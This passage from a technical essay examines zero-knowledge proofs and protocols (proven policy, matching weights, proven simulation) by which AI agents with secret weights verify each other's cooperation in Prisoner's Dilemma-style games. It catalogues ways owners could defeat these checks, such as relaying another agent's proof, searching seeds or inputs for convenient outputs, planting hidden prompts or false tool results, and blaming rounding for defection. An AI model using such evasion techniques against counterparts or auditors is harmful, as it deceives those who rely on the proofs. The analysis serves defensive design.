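FlashProve-Next prevents an owner from reusing an old proof by having the client choose a new nonce (random number) for each request. The nonce is part of the public statement, so the verifier rejects a proof made with an earlier nonce. Nonces are at least 128 bits long, so they practically never repeat. The nonce is separate from the message that the model reads, because otherwise every game would have a new input and proofs about the two fixed texts would no longer apply.

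A nonce doesn't stop a fraudster from presenting another agent's proof as its own. Suppose a fraudster with no trustworthy model talks to two companies at once. It passes the first company's nonce to the second company's honest agent, then gives the resulting proof to the first company. The nonce is fresh and the proof is valid, but the honest agent isn't the one playing against the first company. To prevent this, the public statement should name both players and the game, and each owner should sign it. The honest agent's proof would then name the fraudster as its counterpart, and the first company would notice.

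### Searching for a convenient answer

In *Sable*, a nonce from the verifier stops an owner from rerunning the model until it gives a convenient answer. FlashProve-Next instead derives the random choices from a client nonce, a provider nonce and a secret key that the owner has committed to. Song doesn't guarantee protection against a provider that tries many nonces of its own.

This would undermine the probabilistic guarantee described earlier, in which each model cooperates at least 90 percent of the time and both owners average 2.89. An owner that can choose the nonce needs only ten tries on average to get a defection. It would collect 5 in almost every game while still producing valid proofs. If both owners did this, each would get 1.

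If the counterpart sets the seed, the defection rate stays at 10 percent. But a counterpart that has a copy of the model could search for a seed that suits it, such as one that makes a negotiator accept a low price. The two sides can prevent both kinds of search by choosing the seed together. The owner publishes a hash of a random number, the counterpart replies with its own random number, and the owner then reveals its number. A hash of both numbers becomes the seed. For a move with two options, it is simpler to require the higher-scoring option, which removes the random choice.

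The owner can still search over inputs. It might reorder the facts, change the format of a date or add a harmless sentence until the model gives the desired answer. If a model defects on one wording in a thousand, a program will find one after about a thousand tries. The owner should therefore have to commit to its part of the input before it learns the counterpart's part.

### Prompts, memory and tools

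An agent's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its weights. A model that cooperates by default may defect if its hidden prompt tells it to maximize profit, so a property proof about the weights alone doesn't show how the agent will behave.

In FlashProve-Next, the owner publishes a single identifier, a hash of the commitments to the weights and to the rest of the configuration. The configuration includes the hidden prompts, the templates that arrange them and the key for random choices. Each proof shows, without revealing the configuration, that it matches its commitment and that the model's input was built from it by the committed rules. The owner pads the prompts to a fixed length so that the proof doesn't reveal how long they are.

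FlashProve-Next spot-checks most of the model's computation and tolerates some errors. But it checks the hidden configuration in every proof, so even a small change to the prompt causes rejection. An owner can change the prompt without committing to the weights again, but doing so changes the identifier, so the counterpart can see that something changed but not what changed.

The system also keeps the owner's instructions separate from the counterpart's message. Only the owner's templates can produce the special tokens that mark where instructions begin and end, so a counterpart can't fake these markers to pass off its own text as the owner's instructions.

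An owner could commit to a harmful prompt, such as "cooperate with everyone except Company B", and still make valid proofs about every reply. The counterpart should therefore ask for property proofs about the whole configuration, including the prompt. The owner can run the model with its hidden prompt on a fixed list of inputs and prove the answers. Company B would see how the agent treats it on those inputs without reading the prompt.

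FlashProve-Next doesn't cover other models that help produce a reply, such as a safety filter. It accepts an empty reply as valid if a public code indicates that an outside filter blocked the request. If silence counts as defection, an owner could defect this way and still pass the check. The counterpart should either treat a blocked request as a defection or require a separate identifier and proof for the filter.

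An owner could also influence its agent through memory, for example by inserting a false note between rounds that the counterpart defected last time. To prevent this, FlashProve-Next publishes a hash after each turn, covering the previous hash, the request, the reply and the hidden history that the model will see next. The next proof must show that the model received exactly that history. The counterpart has to keep the latest hash, because otherwise the owner could return to an earlier turn or continue the conversation in two different ways.

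Agents also act on what their tools return, and Song's system doesn't check whether that information is true. This is a particular problem for a conditional policy, because the agent normally learns from a tool whether the counterpart's proofs passed. An owner could falsely tell an honest model that the proofs failed, and the model would defect, as its policy requires. The counterpart can detect this lie, because the model's input is public and anyone can check the proofs again. It can't as easily check a result from a private database or a website.

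*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also covers tool results. The system uses zkTLS to prove what a website's server sent over an encrypted connection, and a zkVM to prove that a program ran correctly on given inputs. It combines these proofs with one proof of the model's computation over the whole transcript, including every tool call.

Wang and colleagues proved a 512-token transcript from the small model GPT-2 in about 205 seconds, or 0.40 seconds per token. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. They also proved a session of a real coding assistant in about 100 seconds.

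Such a proof shows where the data came from but not whether it is true, and the owner might control the website that supplied it. The owner could also run the whole task ten times, getting new tool results each time, and prove only the run it liked best. The counterpart could prevent this by requiring the owner to register each task before starting it and by treating an unfinished task as a defection.

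### Rounding differences

An owner can meet all these conditions and still act using a slightly different model from the one its proofs cover. Proofs usually cover an integer version of the model, while companies usually serve a floating-point version.

The two versions often disagree. *Sable* reports that its integer model and the original 16-bit model have the same highest-scoring next token at 86.3 percent of positions in ordinary text. For FlashProve, the two versions disagree at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If disagreements were independent across positions, the two versions would give the same ten-token reply about 23 percent of the time for *Sable* and 49 percent for FlashProve, using the 6.8 percent figure.

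One would expect most disagreements to be close calls between two plausible words. When the move is a single token, the result therefore depends on how strongly the model prefers to cooperate. A language model gives each possible token a score, and the difference between two scores determines their relative probability. *Sable* mentions score errors of "a few nats", where one nat is one unit of score. Suppose that rounding makes the served model's score for "cooperate" 2 units lower, relative to "defect", than the integer model's:

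| Integer model's probability of cooperating | Served model's probability of cooperating | Served model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 13% | Defect |
| 60% | 17% | Defect |
| 90% | 55% | Cooperate |
| 99% | 93% | Cooperate |

In the first two rows, the owner can prove that its model cooperates, yet the agent defects. The counterpart could instead require a proof that the score for "cooperate" exceeds the score for "defect" by a wide margin, such as 5 units. This adds little to the proof, which already compares the scores.

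A margin protects against accidental differences but not against a dishonest owner, who could search for weights that cooperate when rounded and defect otherwise. If a counterpart sees a defection, the owner can blame ordinary rounding errors, and the counterpart can't tell whether the owner cheated.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, studied how to reduce the gap. In tests on nine language models, they found that rounding the numbers computed during a run lowers quality more than rounding the weights does. The lookup tables that replace functions such as softmax can lower it even more. In several large models, much of the loss came from one table, used to keep the numbers in each layer at a standard scale. Making only that table more precise restored nearly all of the original quality.

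Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error as the average difference between the two models' outputs over a chosen distribution of inputs, so the result depends on the inputs and the measure of difference. A counterpart needs to know whether the two models make different moves in situations from the game, and an average over encyclopedia articles is weak evidence of this. An ordinary proof also covers only the integer model, so the counterpart would have to trust the owner's account of what the served model did.

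The cleanest solution is to let the integer model make the move, so that the proven model is the agent that acts. This is already practical. With one request at a time, the integer model in *Sable* generates 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 21.0 for the 16-bit original. With 32 requests at once, it runs at 79 percent of the speed of a standard 8-bit version.

The integer model is somewhat worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 8.3 percent higher than the original's, compared with 0.7 percent higher for the 8-bit version. But integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An owner may still want to use the floating-point model for the conversation and the integer model only for the final answer. The floating-point model would then write part of the integer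 model's input, and the owner could again search for a convenient wording.

Song, by contrast, proves claims about the floating-point computation that the company actually serves. Yoon and colleagues estimate that simulating all of it exactly would make proofs more than 1,200 times slower. FlashProve-Next instead samples pieces of the computation and checks that each result is within a proven error limit. Each check starts from the numbers the server used, so errors don't build up from one piece to the next. In tests on five models, the method never rejected an honest result in about 1.85 million matrix operations and 1.96 million other steps.

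Song's fastest version took 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the secrets hidden. Because of the error limits, the check may also accept either of two answers with nearly equal scores, so a counterpart would still want proof of a clear margin between the scores.

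## What the proofs reveal, and what a refusal to prove tells

The fifth premise is that a proof reveals only what its maker means to reveal. Zero knowledge guarantees part of this, because a counterpart can learn nothing from the proof that it couldn't learn from the public statement. The guarantee doesn't make the statement itself harmless, and it doesn't cover whether or when a proof arrives, or who else sees it.

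### What stays visible

The public statement in a proof of inference includes the input, the output and, in FlashProve, the model's architecture. According to Song, even when a commercial model's proofs leak nothing, its customers see how many tokens of hidden reasoning the model produced, how long the reply took, and when the provider changed the model. If an agent reasons longer as an offer approaches the agent's limit, a counterpart can use the token count to find that limit.

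A property proof can also reveal too much. To discourage haggling, a seller might prove that its agent never accepts less than $40, but buyers would then offer exactly $40.

A weight commitment hides the weights only while its random numbers stay secret. Weights rounded to a few bits have few possible values, so without random numbers an auditor could test guesses row by row. The trainer in *zkLLMPoT* therefore uses a separate random number for each row. Song warns that anyone who obtains the random numbers can test guesses the same way, so an owner has to protect them for as long as the weights are worth hiding.

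### Leaks that add up

Although *Sable*'s proofs aren't zero-knowledge, a single one reveals very little about the weights. The prover encodes a list of about 8.4 million weights as a list twice as long, and the verifier sees 612 of its entries, or about 0.004 percent. But each proof reveals new random entries, so enough proofs would reveal all the weights. Any half of the encoded list determines the rest, just as any two of the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 were enough to recover the line 3 + 5x.

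Each proof shows the verifier 153 of the 2^22 groups of four entries, so after T proofs it has seen a share of about 1 − e^(−153T/2^22). This share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, which is enough for a client to calculate every weight. If an agent proved 1,000 moves a day and its counterparts pooled their proofs, they could calculate its weights after about 19 days.

FlashProve hides the weights, but its padding of random numbers runs out. According to *Sable*, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, in line with the roughly 16 million that Pogorelec reports. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, one GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit on full 1,024-token requests, but a thousand GPUs would take less than two days.

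An agent that needs each proof immediately can't wait for a batch to fill, so it might use a whole batch for one move. The owner can always make a new commitment, but a counterpart that accepts only one commitment per agent would then need a proof that the old and new commitments match.

Song's system avoids this limit by checking the opened parts of the commitment inside the proof, where the verifier never sees them. It still depends on using each random mask only once. In the earlier example, the prover hid the formula g by sending g + 2m. If it reused m to hide another formula h by sending h + 3m, the verifier could compute 3(g + 2m) − 2(h + 3m) = 3g − 2h, which does not contain m. Song therefore requires the prover to erase each mask after use and never restore one from a saved copy of the computer's memory.

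### When an honest owner can't make a proof

In some systems, an honest prover occasionally can't produce a proof. Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs that push an intermediate number out of its permitted range, and the prover then stops. The client can confirm the failure by rerunning the model if the weights are public, but if they are secret, it can't tell a real failure from a false claim of one.

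These failures also leak information, because whether one happens depends on the secret numbers inside the model. Song shows that even a failure rate of one in about a million replies (2^20) breaks zero knowledge. A client who sends that many requests has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge has only public information, so it can't predict which requests will fail. Someone who suspected that a secret model was a copy of a public one could look for inputs on which the public model fails and try them on the secret one.

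A failure this rare hardly affects the game, since losing one mutual cooperation in a million lowers an agent's average score by 0.000002 points. But the leak matters to an owner who answers millions of requests.

The proven error limits in Song's system prevent such failures, because an honest computation qualifies whenever the GPU's arithmetic stays within them. Any remaining failures must depend only on public facts, such as a published refusal policy or a log of outages. Proofs also have a fixed size, so their length reveals nothing.

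### Proofs that others can read

FlashProve's proofs are single strings that anyone can check, so a counterpart can pass them on. Suppose a supplier proves to Company A that its agent gives a 20 percent discount for prompt payment. Company A can forward the proof to Company B, which can check it without seeing the weights and will then demand the same discount.

A live exchange is harder to pass on. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone could have produced a record that looks like the real exchange, so the record alone convinces nobody else. But the prover needs to make the verifier fix its random numbers in advance. Otherwise the verifier could calculate them by hashing the prover's messages, which would turn the record into a proof that convinces others.

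Designated-verifier proofs, which Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced in 1996, give a single string the same protection. The supplier proves that either the statement is true or the supplier knows Company A's secret key. Company A knows that nobody else has its key and that it didn't make the proof itself, so it can conclude that the statement is true. Company B can't conclude this, because Company A could have used its key to make the proof even if the statement were false. The extra check takes very little computation compared with running a language model.

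This also stops a fraudster from passing off an honest agent's proof as its own. The honest agent addresses its proof to the fraudster, who could therefore have forged it, so nobody else has reason to believe it.

Designated-verifier proofs don't always keep Company A from giving Company B evidence of the supplier's claim. If the supplier also signs the statement, the signature shows Company B that the supplier made the claim. The supplier and Company A can instead authenticate messages with a shared key, since either of them could have produced such a message. Company A could also keep its key in a device that provably never forges proofs, and Company B would then believe the proofs Company A forwards. Designated-verifier proofs would also help a cartel, whose members could convince one another without creating evidence that would convince a regulator.

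### Silence as bad news

A counterpart can also learn something when an owner could have made a proof but didn't. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up revealing it, even if they would prefer not to. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose there are five equally common models, which cooperate 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Trading partners pay an agent $1 for each percentage point of cooperation they expect. If every owner stays silent, each gets the average, $50. The owners of the two best models can earn more by proving their rates, but once they do, partners expect less from the other three.

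| Models whose owners are still silent | Payment for staying silent | Owners who gain by proving |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | $50 | 90% and 70% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | $30 | 50% |
| 30%, 10% | $20 | 30% |
| 10% | $10 | None |

In the end, partners know every model's rate, because only the worst owner has nothing to gain from a proof.

The argument holds only if owners know their own model's rate and can't prove a false one. Soundness rules out false proofs, but an owner who has never tested its model may be silent because it doesn't know the rate. The argument also requires that making a proof uses no resources, that partners know every owner could make one, and that payments rise whenever partners' expectations improve.

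If a proof costs $25, the owners of the 90 and 70 percent models still make one. The owner of the 50 percent model would keep $25 after paying for the proof but $30 by staying silent, so that owner stays silent and the unravelling stops.

If proofs are free but half of each model's owners cannot make one, the silent group includes some good models. An owner who stays silent then earns about $41. The owners of the 30 and 10 percent models prefer this to proving their true rates, so they stay silent even if they can make a proof.

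Both obstacles apply to AI agents today. Proofs about large models take a lot of computation, and no owner can yet prove that a model reciprocates in open conversation. A counterpart should therefore read little into a missing proof now, but more if such proofs become common and easy to compute.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, unravelling may not start even if proofs are free, because the counterpart has only two possible moves. Suppose 60 percent of models are reciprocators and 40 percent always defect. An agent averages 1.8 by cooperating with a silent counterpart and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Reciprocators already get 3, so they gain nothing from a proof and everyone can stay silent.

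If agents instead defect against anyone who doesn't provide a proof, every reciprocator provides one. Only defectors are then left without a proof, so defecting against agents without one is the right choice. Agents average 2.2 under this convention. Both conventions are stable, so players may need to agree to demand proofs.

A zero-knowledge proof can keep the weights secret however many properties an owner proves, but counterparts could demand proof of one property after another and treat each refusal as an admission. This unravelling would weaken selective transparency. An owner could publish a fixed list of properties it will prove and refuse all other requests. If it always kept to the list, counterparts could infer nothing about the answer from a refusal. But owners with good answers would gain by making exceptions, which would make other owners' refusals look suspicious again.

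### Disclosing on condition

Unravelling can also fail when one disclosure reveals two facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and Country 2 can accept or fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing the army would discover which.

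In this invented example, the territory is worth 1, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 2 wins a war 80 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. Its expected payoff from war is therefore 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Country 2 is strong. If Country 1 offers 0.2, only a weak Country 2 accepts, and Country 1 averages 0.66. If it offers 0.7, Country 2 always accepts, and Country 1 gets 0.3. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

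A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by inviting inspectors. But suppose Country 1 gains 0.1 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong place. A random attack loses 0.05 on average, so Country 1 won't launch a sneak attack unless it knows where the weak point is. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, because they could reveal it.

An owner who reveals a model's weights to prove that it reciprocates also reveals how to exploit it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can prove that the model reciprocates without revealing how to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that this kind of partial disclosure is enough to avoid waste in some games but not in others.

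Their solution is a conditional disclosure device, which reads the other players' devices and then decides how to act and whether to disclose its owner's private information. Country 2's device would admit inspectors only if Country 1 had submitted the agreed device, which offers a fair split and never attacks the weak point. Otherwise it would disclose nothing and punish Country 1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Two conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

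- Some joint plan produces the payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a shared random signal.
- Each player, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others coordinated to hold it down.

In the example, the countries could agree that Country 2 gets 0.75 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 would then average 0.69 instead of 0.66, a strong Country 2 would get 0.75 instead of 0.7, and there would be no war.

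Without verifiable disclosure, this plan would fail because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong. Françoise Forges's 2013 theorem allowed conditional devices but not verifiable disclosure, so it needed the further condition that no player gains by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their players can't fake a disclosure.

The theorem assumes that players can verifiably disclose all their private information and that the devices can read one another. Players also have to agree on a plan. The punishment may work only if the cheater doesn't know the other players' private information, so each device discloses its player's information only to players who submitted the agreed device.

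Like CliqueBot, these devices recognize only exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program normally discloses and cooperates only if it finds that the other programs do, but with a small probability ε it does both without checking. They prove that a cheater gains at most u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. For u = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.1.

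Losing the secret may matter more than losing the payoff, because the owner can't make it secret again. If the program discloses unconditionally 1 percent of the time, a cheater who keeps trying will learn the secret after about 100 attempts on average.

### Committing to hidden rules

A player that shares its program may immediately reveal its private information, since the other side can read it in the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate parts of the program, or letting copies of the agents examine each other inside a sealed environment that reports only their decisions. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs to bind a player to rules that nobody else sees.

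The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He set a secret minimum price and left it with his lawyer, so that he couldn't change it after seeing the publisher's bid. But the lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much.

Cryptography can replace the lawyer. A seller first publishes a commitment to its rules and proves that the rules have certain properties, for example that a buyer does best by stating what the item is worth to it. After the buyer bids, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules.

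Canetti and colleagues require this protocol to hide the rules and to bind the seller to them. To test hiding, they compare two sets of rules that have the same proven properties and produce the same outcome for the same bid. A buyer who sees the messages from both, in random order, must be unable to guess which is which with a probability noticeably better than one half. To bind the seller, the protocol must include a check that fails, except with a tiny probability, if the seller did not fix suitable rules beforehand and follow them. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a protocol can do both without the seller revealing the rules, even afterwards.

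An owner could also commit to a whole conditional policy, prove that it cooperates with any counterpart that supplies a certain proof, and keep the rest secret. This is practical for a short program, but proving such a property for a large model's whole policy runs into the difficulties described earlier.

Even with a zero-knowledge proof, the outcome reveals something about the agent's rules. Suppose an agent accepts any offer at or above a secret minimum, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. If a counterpart can make offers without being held to them, it can halve the remaining possibilities with each one and find the minimum in ten offers. An honest lawyer giving the same answers would reveal just as much, so the owner has to limit how many offers each counterpart can make and prevent it from coming back under a new name.

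## Protocols in which two agents act on each other's proofs

The sixth premise is that each side can base its move on the other's proof without creating an endless chain of conditions and without either side losing by moving first. Testing this requires specifying who sends what, in what order, and what happens if something doesn't arrive.

Nobody appears to have published a protocol in which two agents act on proofs about each other's weights. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gateway through which agents exchange proofs that a hidden value meets a condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove that each of its actions respects a contract, but these proofs are not about its weights.

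Another idea relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run calculations on data without decrypting it. An owner would send its counterpart an encrypted copy of its agent. The counterpart would run a test on the copy and return the encrypted result for the owner to decrypt. But the owner would see only a yes or a no, and wouldn't know what the test checked, which might be whether the agent gives in to threats. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner reads the statement before proving it.

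Known components are enough to build at least five such protocols, but nobody seems to have run any of them between two agents with secret weights.

| Protocol | What each side learns about its counterpart |
|---|---|
| Matching weights | Its commitment hides the same weights |
| Known record | Its move comes from a recognized model with a good record |
| Proven policy | Its model cooperates if told that the other side passed a check, and defects if told that the other side failed |
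| Proven simulation | How its model responds to the other side's latest answer, round by round |
| Disclosed rule | The short program that decides its move, but not its weights |

Whenever a model makes the move, its owner has to attach a proof of inference that names both players and includes a fresh nonce. Failing to respond counts as defection. Each owner commits to the model's weights and the rest of its configuration, such as hidden prompts.

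### Matching weights

This protocol is CliqueBot for secret models:

1. Each owner publishes a weight commitment.
2. The owners draw a random number r together.
3. Each owner uses r to combine all its weights into one number, announces that number, and proves that it follows from the commitment.
4. If the two numbers agree, both models receive the same description of the game and give their highest-scoring answer. Otherwise both agents defect.

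The owners must draw r after publishing their commitments. Suppose the weights are (3, 5) and everyone already knows r will be 4. The combined number is 3(1 − 4) + 5·4 = 11. A cheater could then commit to (7, 8), which also gives 7(1 − 4) + 8·4 = 11.

Announcing the number leaks a little information, because anyone who suspects that the secret model is a copy of a public one can calculate the public model's number and compare the two. When one provider serves both agents, as will often happen, it can prove that the commitments match without announcing anything.

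Neither side needs to predict the other, so there is no regress. The provider should check beforehand that the model answers "cooperate", because two copies that both defect also match.

The models have to receive the same text, so if one agent is buying and the other selling, the text can describe both roles and ask for a plan that covers both. The two copies then produce the same plan, and each agent carries out its own part. But the plan can't use anything that only one owner knows, such as the highest price its customer would pay.

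### Known record

Two agents with different models can rely on what those models have done before:

1. A registry lists weight commitments, together with each model's record in past games.
2. Each agent names its entry in the registry.
3. Each agent cooperates if its counterpart's record is good enough, and attaches a proof that the move came from the registered model.

Standards for the registry already exist. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes ERC-7992, which covers registering models and checking proofs of inference on a blockchain.

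Registered models have a good record if they cooperate often with one another and rarely with unregistered models. Suppose they cooperate in a share a of games with one another and a share b of games with unregistered models. An owner who submits a registered model that cooperates averages 3a, and one who submits an unregistered defector averages 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b. If a is 95 percent and b is 5 percent, the cooperator averages 2.85 and the defector 1.2. If b rises to 50 percent, the defector averages 3, so owners do better by submitting defectors.

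Honest newcomers find it hard to join when agents treat strangers strictly. If a new model cooperates but others cooperate with it only 5 percent of the time, its payoff averages 0.15 per game, so its owner would rather have it defect than build a record this way. An auditor's pass-rate test could substitute for the missing record.

The protocol avoids a regress because the record concerns games that are already over. This is also its weakness, because a model that cooperates when $1 is at stake and defects when $1 million is at stake will have no defections on its record until the first large game.

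### Proven policy

A third protocol adds the name of the checking procedure to the two fixed texts described earlier, which tell a model that its counterpart's proofs passed or failed.

The checking procedure is an ordinary public program that the owners agree on in advance. It accepts a counterpart if valid proofs show that the committed model answers "cooperate" to the passed text and "defect" to the failed text. The protocol then has four steps:

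1. Each owner publishes its commitment.
2. Once both commitments are public, the two sides exchange nonces. Each owner runs its model on both texts and proves the two answers.
3. Each side runs the checking procedure on its counterpart's proofs. Anyone else can do the same and will get the same result.
4. Each side makes the move that its model gave for the text matching the result.

The answer to the passed text shows the counterpart that the model will cooperate if the counterpart's own proofs pass, so the counterpart won't end up with 0. The answer to the failed text deters the counterpart from submitting a defecting model, because defecting would earn it 1 instead of 5.

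Two texts and two answers allow only four policies. The table shows how each does against a counterpart with the required policy.

| Answer to the passed text | Answer to the failed text | Result of the check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | Passed | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Failed | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | Failed | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Failed | 1 |

The procedure rejects the unconditional cooperator in the second row, even though that model would never exploit anyone. If the procedure accepted it, owners would lose nothing by switching to unconditional cooperation. Once enough of them had switched, a defector could collect 5 from each.

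PrudentBot, a program from Barasz and colleagues, imposes the same two conditions. It cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it and will defect against a program that always defects. When two PrudentBots with limited search lengths meet, each has to prove that one of the other's searches would fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how long such a proof must be, which is an unsolved question. If the proof is too long, both programs defect. The proven policy protocol avoids this problem because a model's response to a failed check is the output of a single run on a fixed text.

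### Why there is no regress

If both agents follow a rule such as "cooperate if the counterpart will", each has to wait for the other's decision. The rule "accept any model that accepts mine" has the same problem, because each agent has to find out what the other accepts.

The two texts end this chain because they name a procedure and leave out the counterpart's policy. The procedure has fixed code and checks two finite runs of each model, so four runs are enough. The agents can then choose their moves without running the models again, because the proofs already contain the answers.

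The texts are part of the procedure's code, and they also have to identify that code. They can do so with a registry number, such as "procedure 17", as long as the registry fixes the code behind that number before any owner publishes a commitment. Using a hash of the code would be circular, because writing the hash into the texts would change the code and therefore the hash.

This also avoids defining a reciprocator circularly, as a model that cooperates with other reciprocators. A model qualifies by responding correctly to two texts. Qualifying does not depend on whether the text it receives in a real game is true, which the counterpart can check by running the procedure itself.

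### Why the order matters

The agents must first make their commitments, then give their policy proofs, and then make their moves. Canetti and colleagues describe a general form of the first two steps, called a commit-then-prove scheme, in which the prover fixes its secret once and can then prove any number of statements about it.

If one company could prove its policy before the other had chosen a model, it would have an unfair advantage. Suppose Company A proves that its model will cooperate 60 percent of the time, but only with a model that always cooperates. Company B then averages 1.8 if it submits such a model and gets 1 if it refuses, so it accepts, and Company A averages 3.8. If both companies have to publish commitments before either proves anything, Company A must choose its policy without knowing whether Company B will accept it. If both companies choose this policy, neither model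 always cooperates, so each company gets 1.

Sending policy proofs first carries little risk. They reveal two answers that the owner wants its counterpart to know, and if the counterpart takes the proofs and leaves, the owner loses only the resources spent making them. Disclosing more can be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an earlier scheme, by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, in which players disclose their private information unconditionally, so a player who has to punish a cheater is open to exploitation.

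Finding a safe order for the moves is harder. If two companies exchange files, whichever sends second already has the other's file and can keep its own. Splitting each file into 100 pieces reduces the loss to one piece, but the second sender still gains by withholding its last piece. If the first sender expects this, it won't send its own last piece, which removes the second sender's reason to send the piece before that, and so on back to the start. The companies can solve this by giving both files to a program that releases them only if both moves match the proven policies. With such a program, the sixth premise holds for models that choose between fixed texts.

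An honest owner's proofs can also fail by accident, for example by arriving late. Its own model still receives the "passed" text, so it cooperates and gets 0. To prevent this, the texts can report a single joint result, which is "passed" only if both sides' proofs pass. If either side's proofs fail by accident, each side then gets 1. If each side's proofs fail 1 percent of the time, an honest owner averages 1 + 2 × 0.99², or about 2.96.

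### How reliable the proofs must be

As with a forged proof, a defector who passes the check with probability q gets an average payoff of 1 + 4q. If q is at most 0.5, this is no better than the payoff of 3 from cooperating.

This is a generous limit, but q has to include every way of passing the check and then defecting, such as forged proofs, software errors and having a different agent act. It also has to include all of a cheater's attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and the cheater can retry in private, 69 attempts raise q above 0.5.

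The limit on q depends on T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Defecting gains nothing as long as q is at most 2/(T − 1), which is 0.5 for the standard T of 5 but only 0.1 for a T of 21.

Making and checking proofs also reduces an owner's payoff by some number of points c, from 3 to 3 − c, so c has to be below 2. If a cheater's attempt reduces its own payoff by c as well, the limit on q stays at 0.5. If the attempt doesn't reduce the cheater's payoff, the limit falls to (2 − c)/4, which is 0.25 when c is 1 and 0.05 when c is 1.8.

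An owner also needs enough honest counterparts. Suppose a share d of them try to cheat. The owner gets 3 from an honest counterpart, 0 from a cheater who passes and 1 from a cheater who fails. Taking part is better than mutual defection if d is below (2 − c)/(2 + q). When q is 0.1, an owner can tolerate about 90 percent cheaters if its costs are 0.1, and about 48 percent if they are 1.

Even when all these conditions hold, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an owner who sends proofs when no one else does gets 1 − c. Owners need some other reason to expect cooperation, such as a marketplace that requires proofs from everyone.

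### Proven simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot runs its counterpart's code, which the owner of a secret model won't hand over. Each owner can instead run its own model and prove the result:

1. Each owner publishes its commitment.
2. In the first round, each model receives a text telling it that the counterpart cooperated, and answers "cooperate" or "defect".
3. The owners reveal their models' answers at the same time, with proofs.
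4. The owners generate a random number together, which ends the game with probability ε. If it does, the latest answers are the moves.
5. Otherwise, each model receives the counterpart's latest answer and the owners repeat steps 3 and 4.

As with the ε-grounded FairBot, ε can be at most 1/3 with the standard payoffs, and at that maximum the game lasts three rounds on average. A model that always defects gets an average payoff of 1 + 4ε, so ε takes the place of the probability that a defector passes the check.

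The models must not learn which round is the last, or they could cooperate until then and defect at the end. The proofs enforce this by showing exactly what each model received. The owners don't know which round is the last either, because they draw the random number only after the answers are in. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about hiding the end from programs that simulate one another. Those programs can't tell how many steps come after them, so they can't tell whether they are in a simulation.

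Cooper and colleagues also had to deal with private randomness, because a program that makes its own random choices may act differently in a simulation than in the real game. Their solution detects when a simulated program uses private random numbers, so that others can punish it. A proof of inference already solves this problem if the owners derive all random choices from a shared seed.

Proven simulation extends easily to three or more players because they share the rounds and everyone sees every answer. By contrast, if each of three ε-grounded programs simulated both of the others with ε at 0.1, every simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this with a shared random sequence that limits the depth of all the simulations together. Their programs can also use the whole history to identify who defected first and whom to punish.

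The protocol also limits what a counterpart can learn, because the counterpart sees only one answer per round and never gets the weights, but it can still use those answers. Lin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that simulation can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

If two players see only each other's latest answer, each model has just two possible inputs. Two proofs per model then determine every round in advance, so this is equivalent to the proven policy protocol. The longer version is worthwhile only if the rounds contain material that nobody could list beforehand, such as successive drafts of a contract.

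### Disclosed rule

An owner can also keep its network secret but publish the short program that decides the agent's move. The program might be the version of FairBot that searches for proofs of up to k characters. The network does everything else, such as finding partners and writing messages.

1. Each owner publishes its rule.
2. Each rule searches for a proof that its counterpart's rule will cooperate with it.
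3. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

Both rules are public, so anyone can run them and see which moves follow. The move needs no proof about weights.

Two such rules cooperate because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. One of its four requirements is that the proof system can describe both rules, so that it can prove that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, they will cooperate. This requires the code of both rules but no information about the networks, as long as a network can't change the move.

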